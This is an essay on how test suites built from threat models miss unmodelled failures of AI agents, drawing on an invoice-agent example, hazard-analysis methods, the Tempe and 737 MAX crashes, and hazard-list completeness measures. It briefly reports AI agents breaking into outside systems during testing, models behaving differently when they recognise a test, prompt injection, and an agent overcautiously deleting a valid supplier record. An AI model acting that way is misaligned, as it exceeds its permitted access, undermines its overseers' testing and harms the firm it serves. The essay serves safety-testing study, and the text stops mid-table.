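# Whether Tests Derived from a Threat Model Miss Failures Nobody Modelled

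## From a threat model to a test suite

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as files, code, email and the web, over many steps. In a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors drew up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI, because an agent's actions directly affect the systems it connects to. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice may send the money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

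Developers therefore test agents before release, and they often decide what to test by starting from a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause harm through a system, by what route and with what result. Security engineers usually use the term for attacks, but here it also covers accidents. A threat-model-derived suite is one in which each test was written to check an item of the threat model. Such a suite can miss failures its developers didn't think of. Engineers in older industries have studied for decades how much such a suite misses, how serious the missed failures are and whether other kinds of testing would find them.

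Those industries use the term "hazard analysis" for drawing up the list. Before anyone uses a system, a team follows a structured procedure to list the ways it could cause harm. Some engineers, including Rushton, Gowers and colleagues in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operating companies, also use the term for estimating probability and consequence and for the decisions that follow. Those later steps depend on the list, because a team can't estimate the probability of a hazard it hasn't identified.

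### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a joinery firm with twelve employees gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox. The agent can read and send email, open attachments, look up purchase orders and edit the supplier list, which holds each supplier's bank details. It can make payments of up to £2,000 on its own, but the owner has to approve anything larger. Every Monday the office manager asks the agent to pay the invoices due that week.

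The firm can draw up its threat model using systematic methods that engineers have developed, instead of just listing whatever worries come to mind. Four of these methods are widely used.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide the system into parts or steps and list how each could fail and what the effect would be. They often also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. One of the invoice agent's steps is reading the amount. A misplaced decimal point is a failure mode of that step, and its effect is a payment ten or a hundred times too large.

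A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A multidisciplinary team with an independent leader works through the engineering drawings and pairs guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" with each location or action. Each pairing yields a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. For example, pairing "more" with "pay the supplier" gives an overpayment or a second payment. Rushton and colleagues credit the technique with raising a highly complete set of deviations, but add that a team may consider the right deviation and still fail to recognise what could cause it. The same scenario also tends to come up several times in one study, which gives the team more chances to spot it but can bore them into proposing less.

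In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts begin by drawing the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe: the controller does not give it when needed, gives it when it would do harm, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they look for conditions that could lead to each unsafe command, including those in which every part works as designed.

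STRIDE is a security checklist developed at Microsoft. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and check each element against the six categories. When checking for spoofing, they would soon think of a thief posing as one of the joinery firm's suppliers. They would be less likely to think of an honest supplier who sends the same invoice twice, because the checklist is about attacks.

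All four methods supply prompts, and the people in the room supply the answers, so the length and quality of the list depend heavily on them; researchers have measured how complete such lists prove to be in process plants and hospitals. An afternoon's work might give the joinery firm this threat model:

1. An outsider poses as a supplier and announces new bank details, and the agent pays the outsider.
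2. An outsider sends an invoice for goods that the firm never ordered, and the agent pays it.
3. An attachment contains hidden text addressed to the agent (a prompt injection), and the agent obeys it, for example by forwarding the contents of the mailbox.
4. A supplier sends an invoice a second time as a reminder, and the agent pays it again.
5. The agent misreads an amount or a currency and pays far too much.
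6. The agent spends more than £2,000 without approval, for instance by splitting one invoice into two payments.
7. A stranger writes in with a plausible question, and the agent's reply discloses someone's wages or bank details.

### Two tests and what a pass establishes

To turn an item into a scenario test, a developer has to specify a starting state, a task, a trigger and an oracle. The trigger is the event that introduces the hazard, and the oracle is the rule, program or judge that determines whether a run counts as a failure. The table lists these four parts for the changed bank details and the duplicate invoice. Both tests run in a simulated mailbox with a simulated bank.

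| | Changed bank details | Duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Forty ordinary emails; a supplier list with Marsh Timber's account number; an open order from Marsh Timber for £1,840 | The same mailbox and list; bank records of a £1,840 payment for Marsh Timber's invoice 2093, twelve days ago |
| Task | Pay the invoices that fall due this week | Pay the invoices that fall due this week |
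| Trigger | An email from an address one letter away from Marsh Timber's own, with a convincing invoice for £1,840 and a new account number | A polite reminder from Marsh Timber's real address, with invoice 2093 attached under a new file name |
| Oracle | A program reads the bank records after the run and reports a failure if money went to an account that was not on the original supplier list | A program reads the bank records after the run and reports a failure if they show two payments for invoice 2093 |

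Suppose the agent passes the first test. The developer has learned that this version of the agent did not pay the thief on one occasion, given one particular email. Agents can behave differently from run to run, so she runs the test 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails each run with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, she can say at 95% confidence that the agent fails this test less than about 1% of the time.

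That result is useful for the scenario tested, but it provides very little evidence about a thief who has broken into Marsh Timber's real mailbox and writes from the correct address, with months of genuine correspondence quoted underneath. None of the 300 runs included such an email, and running the same scenario another 3,000 times would not add one.

The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* illustrates the same difficulty with a charity's agent that handles donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. Someone might conclude from this that no leak occurred in the tests, that the model passed its evaluation, that the system will not leak in use, or even that it cannot leak. The tests are good evidence for the first two claims. To predict behaviour in use, the charity would need reason to think that real requests resemble the tests. To claim that a leak is impossible, it would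 need a barrier outside the model, as the joinery firm would have if its bank refused all payments to unlisted accounts.

A pass can also be worthless because an agent that never pays anybody passes both tests. The developer needs to check that the agent pays genuine invoices on time, or she may choose the agent that does the least.

### How frontier developers choose their evaluations

The companies that build the most capable models work in much the same order. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must give the company's criteria for choosing which threat models to assess, then the threat models themselves, and then evidence about each AI model's capabilities and behaviour, including evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits that company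 to evaluate the specific threats and scenarios that its threat modelling has identified. The framework sorts them into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

These documents are about catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and other research. The joinery firm could lose all its money and the harm would still be far below what either company's document covers. Anyone who deploys an agent for ordinary office work still has to write a threat model for that work.

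Both companies are cautious about what their evaluations prove. OpenAI treats a one-off test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is unusually explicit about how much its argument depends on the list of threats. Its case on misalignment, meaning models with aims or habits that their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". If that claim is wrong, good results for the other claims may concern the wrong dangers.

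Safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, would have the same dependence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally to the standard of those industries. The company acknowledged that their rigour would be hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

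### Where a failure drops out

A failure can escape a suite at any of five steps, and only at the first is the trouble that nobody thought of it.

On the last Monday of the month, the agent could pay nine genuine invoices, each only once, for the right amount and under £2,000. If a large customer had not yet settled its bill, the account could then be empty on Tuesday, when the firm has to pay its staff. None of the seven items covers this. It is an unmodelled failure because the threat model, as the firm wrote it before the event, would not have produced a test for it. A team that had worked through STPA's "too early" might have raised it, or might have missed it because they were thinking about fraud. Rushton and colleagues found a comparable weakness offshore, where companies varied in whether they studied start-up, shut-down and maintenance separately from normal running, although these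 irregular periods are likely to be distinctly more hazardous.

At other times the team does think of the failure but judges it too unlikely to matter. The joinery firm might discuss the thief inside Marsh Timber's real mailbox and decide that nobody would go to such trouble for £1,840. A much larger misjudgement of this kind came to light in 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring was not running on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This decision was about monitoring, but teams leave tests out of a suite for the same reason. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable training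 runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing.

A team may also list a danger, take it seriously and still not test for it. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in OpenAI's framework, but the company calls its approach there exploratory and believes that many of these risks are better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluation beforehand. Anthropic names AI, energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could be dangerous. For now it evaluates only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess and argues that faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats anyway. These choices are defensible and openly stated, but they mean that the test suite gives little or no direct warning about the untested fields.

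Other tests check for the right danger under the wrong conditions. The agent works for a few minutes in a simulated mailbox of forty emails, when the real one holds thirty thousand. By the time the false invoice arrives in the real mailbox, the owner may have told the agent three times to stop bothering her with questions. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model built for long tasks, and paused internal use of the model after several incidents. It concluded that evaluations should match the mix and length of real work, and built new ones from the failures it had observed. Improvement on those tests went along with safer behaviour in production.

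Timing is another of these conditions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which Bengio and colleagues count among the major practical obstacles to safety testing.

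Finally, a test can trigger a failure that its results don't show. Suppose the thief's invoice is due next week instead of this week. Acting on the email, the agent replaces Marsh Timber's account number in the supplier list with the thief's but pays nothing yet. The oracle in the table checks only where money went, so it records a pass. The following Monday, the money goes to the thief. Something similar can happen to experienced testers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes break-ins to real organisations' systems that the company found when it reviewed transcripts of earlier test runs.

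### Other places to get tests

Developers have three main alternatives to writing tests from a list. One is open-ended red teaming, in which people or models search for harmful behaviour, choosing their own targets and methods. They devise the test cases and usually use their own judgement as the oracle, so a red-teamer who noticed the empty bank account could report it without needing a rule about wages.

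Fuzzing is automated testing with a very large number of generated or mutated inputs, without a scenario for each. For example, a program might send the invoice agent 100,000 invoices with missing dates, odd currencies and absurd totals. No person can inspect that many runs, so the oracle is normally a general rule that a machine can check, such as "no payment may exceed the total on its invoice".

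Field data are records of what a system did in real use, including logs, incident reports and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by chance. With field data, the test cases come from ordinary use, and the oracle is whoever notices that something went wrong, such as a supplier, a bank or an analyst reading the logs.

Developers already combine these sources with tests from a list. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigns fixed evaluations to "known risks", adds monitoring of real use and adversarial auditing, and describes the shortcomings of each. A mixed method can still depend on the list. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, developers replay the openings of real conversations with a model and grade how it continues. The test cases come from users and may include situations that no threat modeller imagined,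 but the graders are based on undesired behaviours that the company already knew about. If the joinery firm replayed its month-end mailbox this way, the fatal Monday would be among the test cases, but graders written from the seven items would still pass it.

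## What makes a failure unmodelled

A threat model, like any list, doesn't contain what its writers left off it, and this gives a developer no reason to test differently. The joinery firm could admit that its threat model omits running out of money before payday and still reasonably spend its whole testing budget on the seven items listed.

A critic who wants the firm to do something else as well has to defend four premises:

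1. A derived suite inherits the omissions of its threat model, so that if nobody listed a failure, no test will expose it.
2. Real threat models omit a good deal.
3. What they omit matters, because some of the missing failures do serious harm.
4. Other methods find the missing failures at a bearable cost.

The argument needs all four premises. A threat model might omit hundreds of failures that cost a few pounds each, or serious ones that no affordable method would find. In either case, the firm would do better to spend its money testing for the failures already on its list. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and whether they hold may differ between an office agent and a chemical plant. Premise 1 is not quite true, although it looks like a matter of logic.

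### When a test catches something else

Suppose that in the test with the changed bank details, the agent recognises that the email isn't from Marsh Timber and refuses to pay. As a precaution, it then deletes Marsh Timber from the supplier list, along with the genuine account number. Marsh Timber's next real invoice will go unpaid, and a few weeks later the firm may run out of timber. None of the seven items mentions the agent destroying a good record, but this failure occurred in a test written for one of them.

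The developer's oracle checks only the bank records, so the test passes. An oracle that also compared the supplier list before and after the run would flag the deletion, even if its author had thought only of thieves who change account numbers.

A suite can therefore catch an unlisted failure if a scenario happens to contain the right conditions and the oracle is broad enough to detect it. Anthropic's old cybersecurity tests contained the right conditions, but their oracle was too narrow, and the company found the break-ins only on later review. Broad oracles also raise false alarms, which take time to check. If the agent makes a harmless but unexpected change in one run out of ten, somebody has to check about thirty alarms in 300 runs. No oracle would catch the firm's payday problem if the simulated account always holds plenty of money and every run ends on Monday.

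Premise 1 is best read as a strong tendency. A suite of short scenarios with narrow oracles will inherit nearly every omission in its threat model, while a suite of longer, more realistic scenarios with broad oracles will inherit fewer.

### A definition

A failure is unmodelled if the threat model, as written before the event, would not have led a competent tester to write a test for it. The same failure can therefore be unmodelled at one firm but not at another. A failure that causes an accident still counts as unmodelled if the firm adds it to the threat model only afterwards.

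Several other situations look similar from outside, because in each of them the suite passed and the harm happened anyway.

| Situation | What the dated document contains | Example at the joinery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled | Nothing that would lead a tester to the failure | The month-end payments leave no money for wages |
| Modelled and dismissed | The failure, with a reason for not testing it | A thief writes from inside Marsh Timber's real mailbox |
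| Modelled with a wrong assumption | The hazard, with a false belief about the conditions or the people | The agent asks the owner to approve a payment over £2,000, and she approves it without reading |
| Modelled but untested | The hazard, for which nobody wrote a test | The agent tells a stranger what someone earns |
| Unmodelled but known to others | Nothing, although someone outside the team could have supplied it | The bookkeeper knows that the account always runs low before payday |

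Each of these failures would need a different remedy, and none is evidence that the list was too short. The firm could deal with the thief in the mailbox by estimating likelihood better, and with the leaked wages by setting aside an afternoon to write the test. If the owner approves payments without reading them, the firm has to test its belief that she reads them, as well as testing the agent.

The bookkeeper's case counts as unmodelled, since no tester working from the seven items would have found it. But someone already knew about it, and the firm could have closed the gap in its model by inviting one more person to the meeting. Anyone who uses unmodelled failures to argue for expensive new search methods ought to say how many of those failures were of this kind.

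### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

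The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle for a while. It never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from a likely goal, which depended on the label, and a record of recent movement, which it discarded whenever the label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The employee had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video.

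The NTSB found that the design of Uber's automated driving system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but other people at the company knew about them. Trainee operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. The fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. The failure looks unmodelled if judged by the design alone, but the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed an anticipated risk.

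So the answer depends on which document one treats as the threat model. No document was an obvious choice, because the group had a technical system safety team but no formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. A tester working from the operators' training material would have written a jaywalking test right away, but one working from the assumptions built into the software might not have. The software's tests should be judged against the documents its testers used, because a hazard in a training course can't shape a test if nobody tells the testers about it. As far as the published reports show, the crash fits the last row of the table.

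The software might have passed even a jaywalking test if the dummy looked like an ordinary walker. It could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement as long as it labelled them a pedestrian without interruption. The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the software kept changing its label for her, each time erasing the movement history it needed for the prediction. After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian and to keep the movement history when the label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

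Pedestrian behaviour was also only part of what went wrong. Uber relied on an attentive operator as its main protection in emergencies, but it knew that some operators weren't attentive, having caught eighteen of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. A single accident can combine an omission in one part of a system with a known hazard in another, so anyone counting "unmodelled accidents" will often need to count contributing failures instead.

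### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had listed the relevant hazard. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a reading from either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

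Boeing's hazard assessment included MCAS moving the stabiliser to its full authority when it shouldn't. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* recounts that Boeing classed this as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating rested on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, act at once to relieve the forces on the control column, and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with federal regulations and guidance.

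Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator, moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the test did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. In a real aircraft, that fault also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing neither simulated these effects nor included them in the safety assessment report that the NTSB reviewed.

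Three crews met the fault in flight and responded differently. On the Lion Air flight before the fatal one, the captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the trouble return and cut it off again, and the aircraft landed safely. The next crew countered more than twenty automatic nose-down movements in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the data suggest that they later switched the electric trim back on.

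This was a modelled hazard with a wrong assumption, and a longer list of hazards would not have helped. The NTSB's remedy was to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond correctly. For a tester, that means starting the scenario from the cause. Anyone counting omissions must separate accidents like these from hazards that were never modelled, because misclassifying them changes the answer.

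### The problem of description

Suppose the joinery firm had added an eighth item to its threat model, "the agent acts recklessly". When the wages then went unpaid, the firm could say that it had foreseen the problem under item eight, but it could say the same about anything else the agent might do. It could also describe the event as the payment of nine genuine invoices on the last Monday of the month, while a large customer was late in paying, and say that nobody could have foreseen that.

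Lawyers have argued about this for more than a century, because negligence often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. In *Foreseeability Conventions*, Witt and Savige (2023) quote the legal scholar Clarence Morris, who observed that courts call an accident foreseeable if they describe it in general terms and unforeseeable if they describe it in detail. He could find "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts".

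One of Witt and Savige's examples is a flood in Buffalo in January 1959. A badly moored cargo ship broke loose on an icy river and hit a second ship, and the two drifted into a drawbridge whose operator had left early for a tavern. The ships and the wrecked bridge dammed the river, which flooded property for three miles upstream. The flood was a freak event if described step by step, but an ordinary one if described as damage to riverside property from a badly moored ship. Judge Henry Friendly decided the case by asking only whether the riverside owners were foreseeable victims of careless mooring, not whether the damage had come about in a foreseeable manner. Witt and Savige argue that the law uses conventions like this one to fix how general the description should be.

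AI developers will have reasons to describe a failure either very specifically or very generally. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects that some will call an agent's harm unforeseeable because the causal path was new or complex. A developer defending its threat model to a regulator would prefer a general description, under which the model had covered everything. The same company could use both. Disagreement about whether recent break-ins by AI agents were a new kind of failure is partly disagreement about how broadly to describe them.

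For test suites, a suitable convention is to describe a failure in just enough detail for a developer to write a test for it. The test needs a starting state, a trigger and an oracle (a way to tell whether the result is correct). "The agent makes correct payments that leave too little money for a bill due the next day" supplies all three, whereas "The agent acts recklessly" supplies none. The first description also leaves out incidental details such as the day of the week. It covers an unpaid tax bill too, which is reasonable because the same test would probably reveal the failure whichever bill went unpaid.

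### Hindsight

Even with the level of description fixed, someone who knows what happened has trouble judging what a document would have suggested beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students were told no outcome, while others were told that one of the four had happened, which in most cases was false.

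In one group, students who heard no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, compared with 57% among those who heard that the British had won. Hearing that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Across all the accounts, hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students found a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses much more relevant if they believed that the British had gone on to win.

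Asking people to set their knowledge aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average increase was still 9.2 points. When they had to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome would answer, it was 8.7 points. An incident reviewer faces much the same task when asking what the team could have seen at the time.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 890 participants repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact percentages, but the risk of bias is still serious enough to design tests that guard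 against it.

Hindsight can lead someone reviewing a threat model after a failure to make two mistakes. She may blame the team for missing something that was never obvious, or she may reread a vague line in the old document, find that it now looks like a clear warning, and record the failure as modelled. The second mistake makes the threat model seem more complete than it was, and a team that makes it after every incident will never discover that its model has gaps. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who underestimate how much they had to learn become overconfident, and that seeing the past as unsurprising leads to many surprises later.

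### A criterion that assessors can apply

The best protection against hindsight is to use assessors who don't know about the failure. Each assessor gets a description of the system and the threat model as it stood on a date before the failure, then writes a fixed number of tests, say thirty. Each test must be complete, including its oracle, and must cite the line of the threat model that prompted it. Someone else then checks whether any of the tests would have exposed the failure, preferably by running them on the version of the system that failed.

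The limit on the number of tests matters because, without it, an assessor could start from "the agent acts recklessly" and eventually arrive at the payday problem by writing a new threat model. A second group should therefore write tests from the system description alone. If that group finds the failure just as often, the assessors' general knowledge explains the result. This would probably happen with Tempe, because anyone who has driven through a city would think of people crossing in the wrong place.

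The result is a proportion, which can be uncertain. If none of ten assessors writes a test that exposes the payday problem, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of similar assessors would. That is enough to call the failure unmodelled for most purposes, but if two of the ten had exposed it, the label would be debatable.

It also helps to count separately the assessors who test the hazard at all and those whose tests would expose the failure. Nearly everyone who read Boeing's assessment would test for unwanted MCAS movement, because the document names it. Some would start from a faulty sensor, and others would simply move the stabiliser, as Boeing did. If many assessors test the hazard but few would expose the failure, that suggests a wrong assumption, whereas low counts for both suggest an omission.

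Well-known accidents are difficult to assess in this way, since almost all aviation engineers probably know about the 737 MAX. A language model whose training data ended before the event might substitute for human reviewers, if it is competent enough in the field. Otherwise, reviewers can use Fischhoff's false-outcome method and assess the real failure alongside several invented ones that would have seemed equally plausible beforehand. If they decide that the old threat model covered the invented failures too, their verdict on the real one is very weak evidence.

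## How the completeness of a hazard list is measured

Checking whether real threat models omit many hazards requires working out what share of all the hazards a list contains. The joinery firm's list has seven, but nobody knows the total to divide by, because a firm that had the full list would use it instead.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is easier to measure than the completeness of a hazard list. If a program has 2,000 lines and the tests run 1,900 of them, coverage is 95%, and a tool can identify the other 100. But coverage counts only lines that somebody wrote. If the firm's payment software never checks that enough money will be left for wages, the tests could run every line without revealing that the check is missing. Similarly, a developer who tests all seven items in the threat model has covered 100% of the list, even though the list is incomplete.

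Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, after a large US government study used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. These diagrams start from an unwanted event and branch backwards into its possible causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought it more important for analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the trees left out only small contributions to the risk. They were unconvinced by the study's finding that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total.

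### Suokas's three measures

Without the full list, all anyone can do is compare one list with another. Critics had often called safety analyses incomplete, but Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, objected that the criticism had no sound basis either, since hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. Suokas had made a start in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, set out the three measures as fractions:

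- Reliability = hazards found by one team ÷ hazards found by all the teams in the experiment
- Coverage = hazards found by one method ÷ hazards found in the experiment that the method is designed to look for
- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the analysis had identified ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Suppose the joinery firm's bookkeeper and an outside IT consultant list the invoice agent's hazards without seeing the firm's threat model. They list eight hazards, including five of the firm's seven. The three new ones are the unpaid wages, the deletion of a genuine supplier, and an outsider who floods the mailbox so that the agent never gets to the real invoices. Together, the two lists contain ten different hazards, so the firm's list of seven has a reliability of 70% and the second list of eight has a reliability of 80%.

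Reliability can overstate a list's completeness but never understate it, because the teams can't have found more hazards than exist. A team working alone always scores 100%. If a third group added six more hazards, the firm's score would fall to 44% without any change to its list.

Five of the ten hazards are attacks. An analyst who used only STRIDE and found four of them would have a coverage of 80%. Missing the unpaid wages would not lower her coverage, because STRIDE isn't designed to find that hazard. Coverage is therefore more useful to someone choosing between methods than to someone who wants to know what could go wrong.

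Validity has the most independent reference list, since accidents happen whether or not an analyst thought of them. But it is available only late, and Caseley and colleagues point out that even at the end of a system's life, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard. Validity can also score a good list too low. If the firm foresees duplicate invoices and blocks them, they cause no accidents and drop out of the fraction, while the hazards it overlooked stay in.

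In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP had a coverage of 89% and a validity of 71%. Its reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that lead towards an accident and the constant pitfalls of a workplace. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

A trapped finger and an explosion each count as one hazard in all three fractions. To judge how much the omissions mattered, Suokas also looked at the number of accidents and days of absence involved.

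### Estimating what both lists missed

Reliability does not account for hazards that every team missed. Capture-recapture estimates their number from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

The two-list version goes back to Petersen in 1896, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021). Say that *N* hazards exist, that the first team finds *N₁* of them and the second team *N₂*, and that *N₁₂* are on both lists. Assume that the second team is just as likely to find a hazard that the first team found as one that it missed. Then the second team's share of the first list, *N₁₂*/*N₁*, should be about the same as its share of all hazards, *N₂*/*N*.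 Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

*N* = *N₁* × *N₂* / *N₁₂*

For the invoice agent, the estimated total is 7 × 8 / 5, or 11.2. The two groups found ten hazards between them, so by this estimate both missed about one. Multiplying the number of hazards only on the first list by the number only on the second, then dividing by the number on both, gives the same figure, 2 × 3 / 5 = 1.2. The firm's list then contains about 63% of the estimated total, compared with 70% by the reliability measure.

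With such short lists, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If one of the five shared hazards turned out to be two different hazards with similar names, the estimate would rise from 11.2 to 14.

### Two contractors, one requirement

Few organisations pay two teams to analyse the same system, but the UK's Ministry of Defence did so when two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Caseley and colleagues compared the contractors' hazard lists. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other spent 350.

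An independent safety auditor compared the two lists halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end. The mid-point figures come in two versions because the contractors were also considering optional enhancements that the project later abandoned.

| | Mid-point, with enhancements | Mid-point, without enhancements | End |
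|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Reliability (contractors 1 and 2) | 72%, 63% | 80%, 59% | 87%, 89% |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share of estimated total (contractors 1 and 2) | 55%, 48% | 67%, 49% | 85%, 88% |

(The paper prints 60.6% for contractor 1's first reliability figure, but 46 out of 64 is 72%.)

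At the mid-point, each contractor had found between about half and two thirds of the estimated total number of hazards. By the end, each had found more than 85%, and only about one hazard was estimated to be missing from both lists. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists had matured. Contractor 1's list had shrunk by five hazards, excluding the enhancements, while contractor 2's had grown by eight. Caseley and colleagues also found that the lists differed partly because the designs did not have all the same hazards. Even so, the ministry told the winning contractor about some potential omissions.

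The change of auditor may also explain part of the improvement, because the auditor has to decide which hazards on the two lists are the same. Some pairs had almost identical wording. Others needed judgement, such as contractor 1's "Exposure to excessive noise" and contractor 2's "High audible noise level". The auditor could match these, although the second might also refer to noise that gives away soldiers' position to an enemy. The hardest cases were entries that corresponded to several on the other list. Contractor 2 had a single hazard called "Human error", where contractor 1 had a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. Some entries had no match, including excessive vibration on one list and inadequate ventilation on the other, though both seem obvious once someone has mentioned them.

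A stricter auditor would have reported a smaller overlap. If the auditor had rejected five of the final 35 matches, the estimated total would have been about 55 and each contractor's share would have dropped to roughly 75%. Vague entries, by contrast, increase the overlap. If both of the joinery firm's lists included "the agent acts recklessly", an auditor could match it with nearly anything. The convention of describing a failure in just enough detail to write a test for it would help with this too.

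Two teams that list the same hazard may still rate its severity differently. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose negligible and the other chose catastrophic. Most of the large disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs. But a developer who writes tests only for severe hazards could have written quite different suites from the two lists.

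### When both teams miss the same hazards

The estimate of 47 hazards depends on the assumption that a hazard on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. That is hard to believe, because any experienced engineer might think of noise and vibration, but hardly anyone would think of a strange interaction between two subsystems.

Suppose there are really 70 hazards, of which 42 are easy and 28 are hard. Two teams work separately, and each has a 90% chance of finding any given easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, the results would look like this:

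| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hazards | 42 | 28 | 70 |
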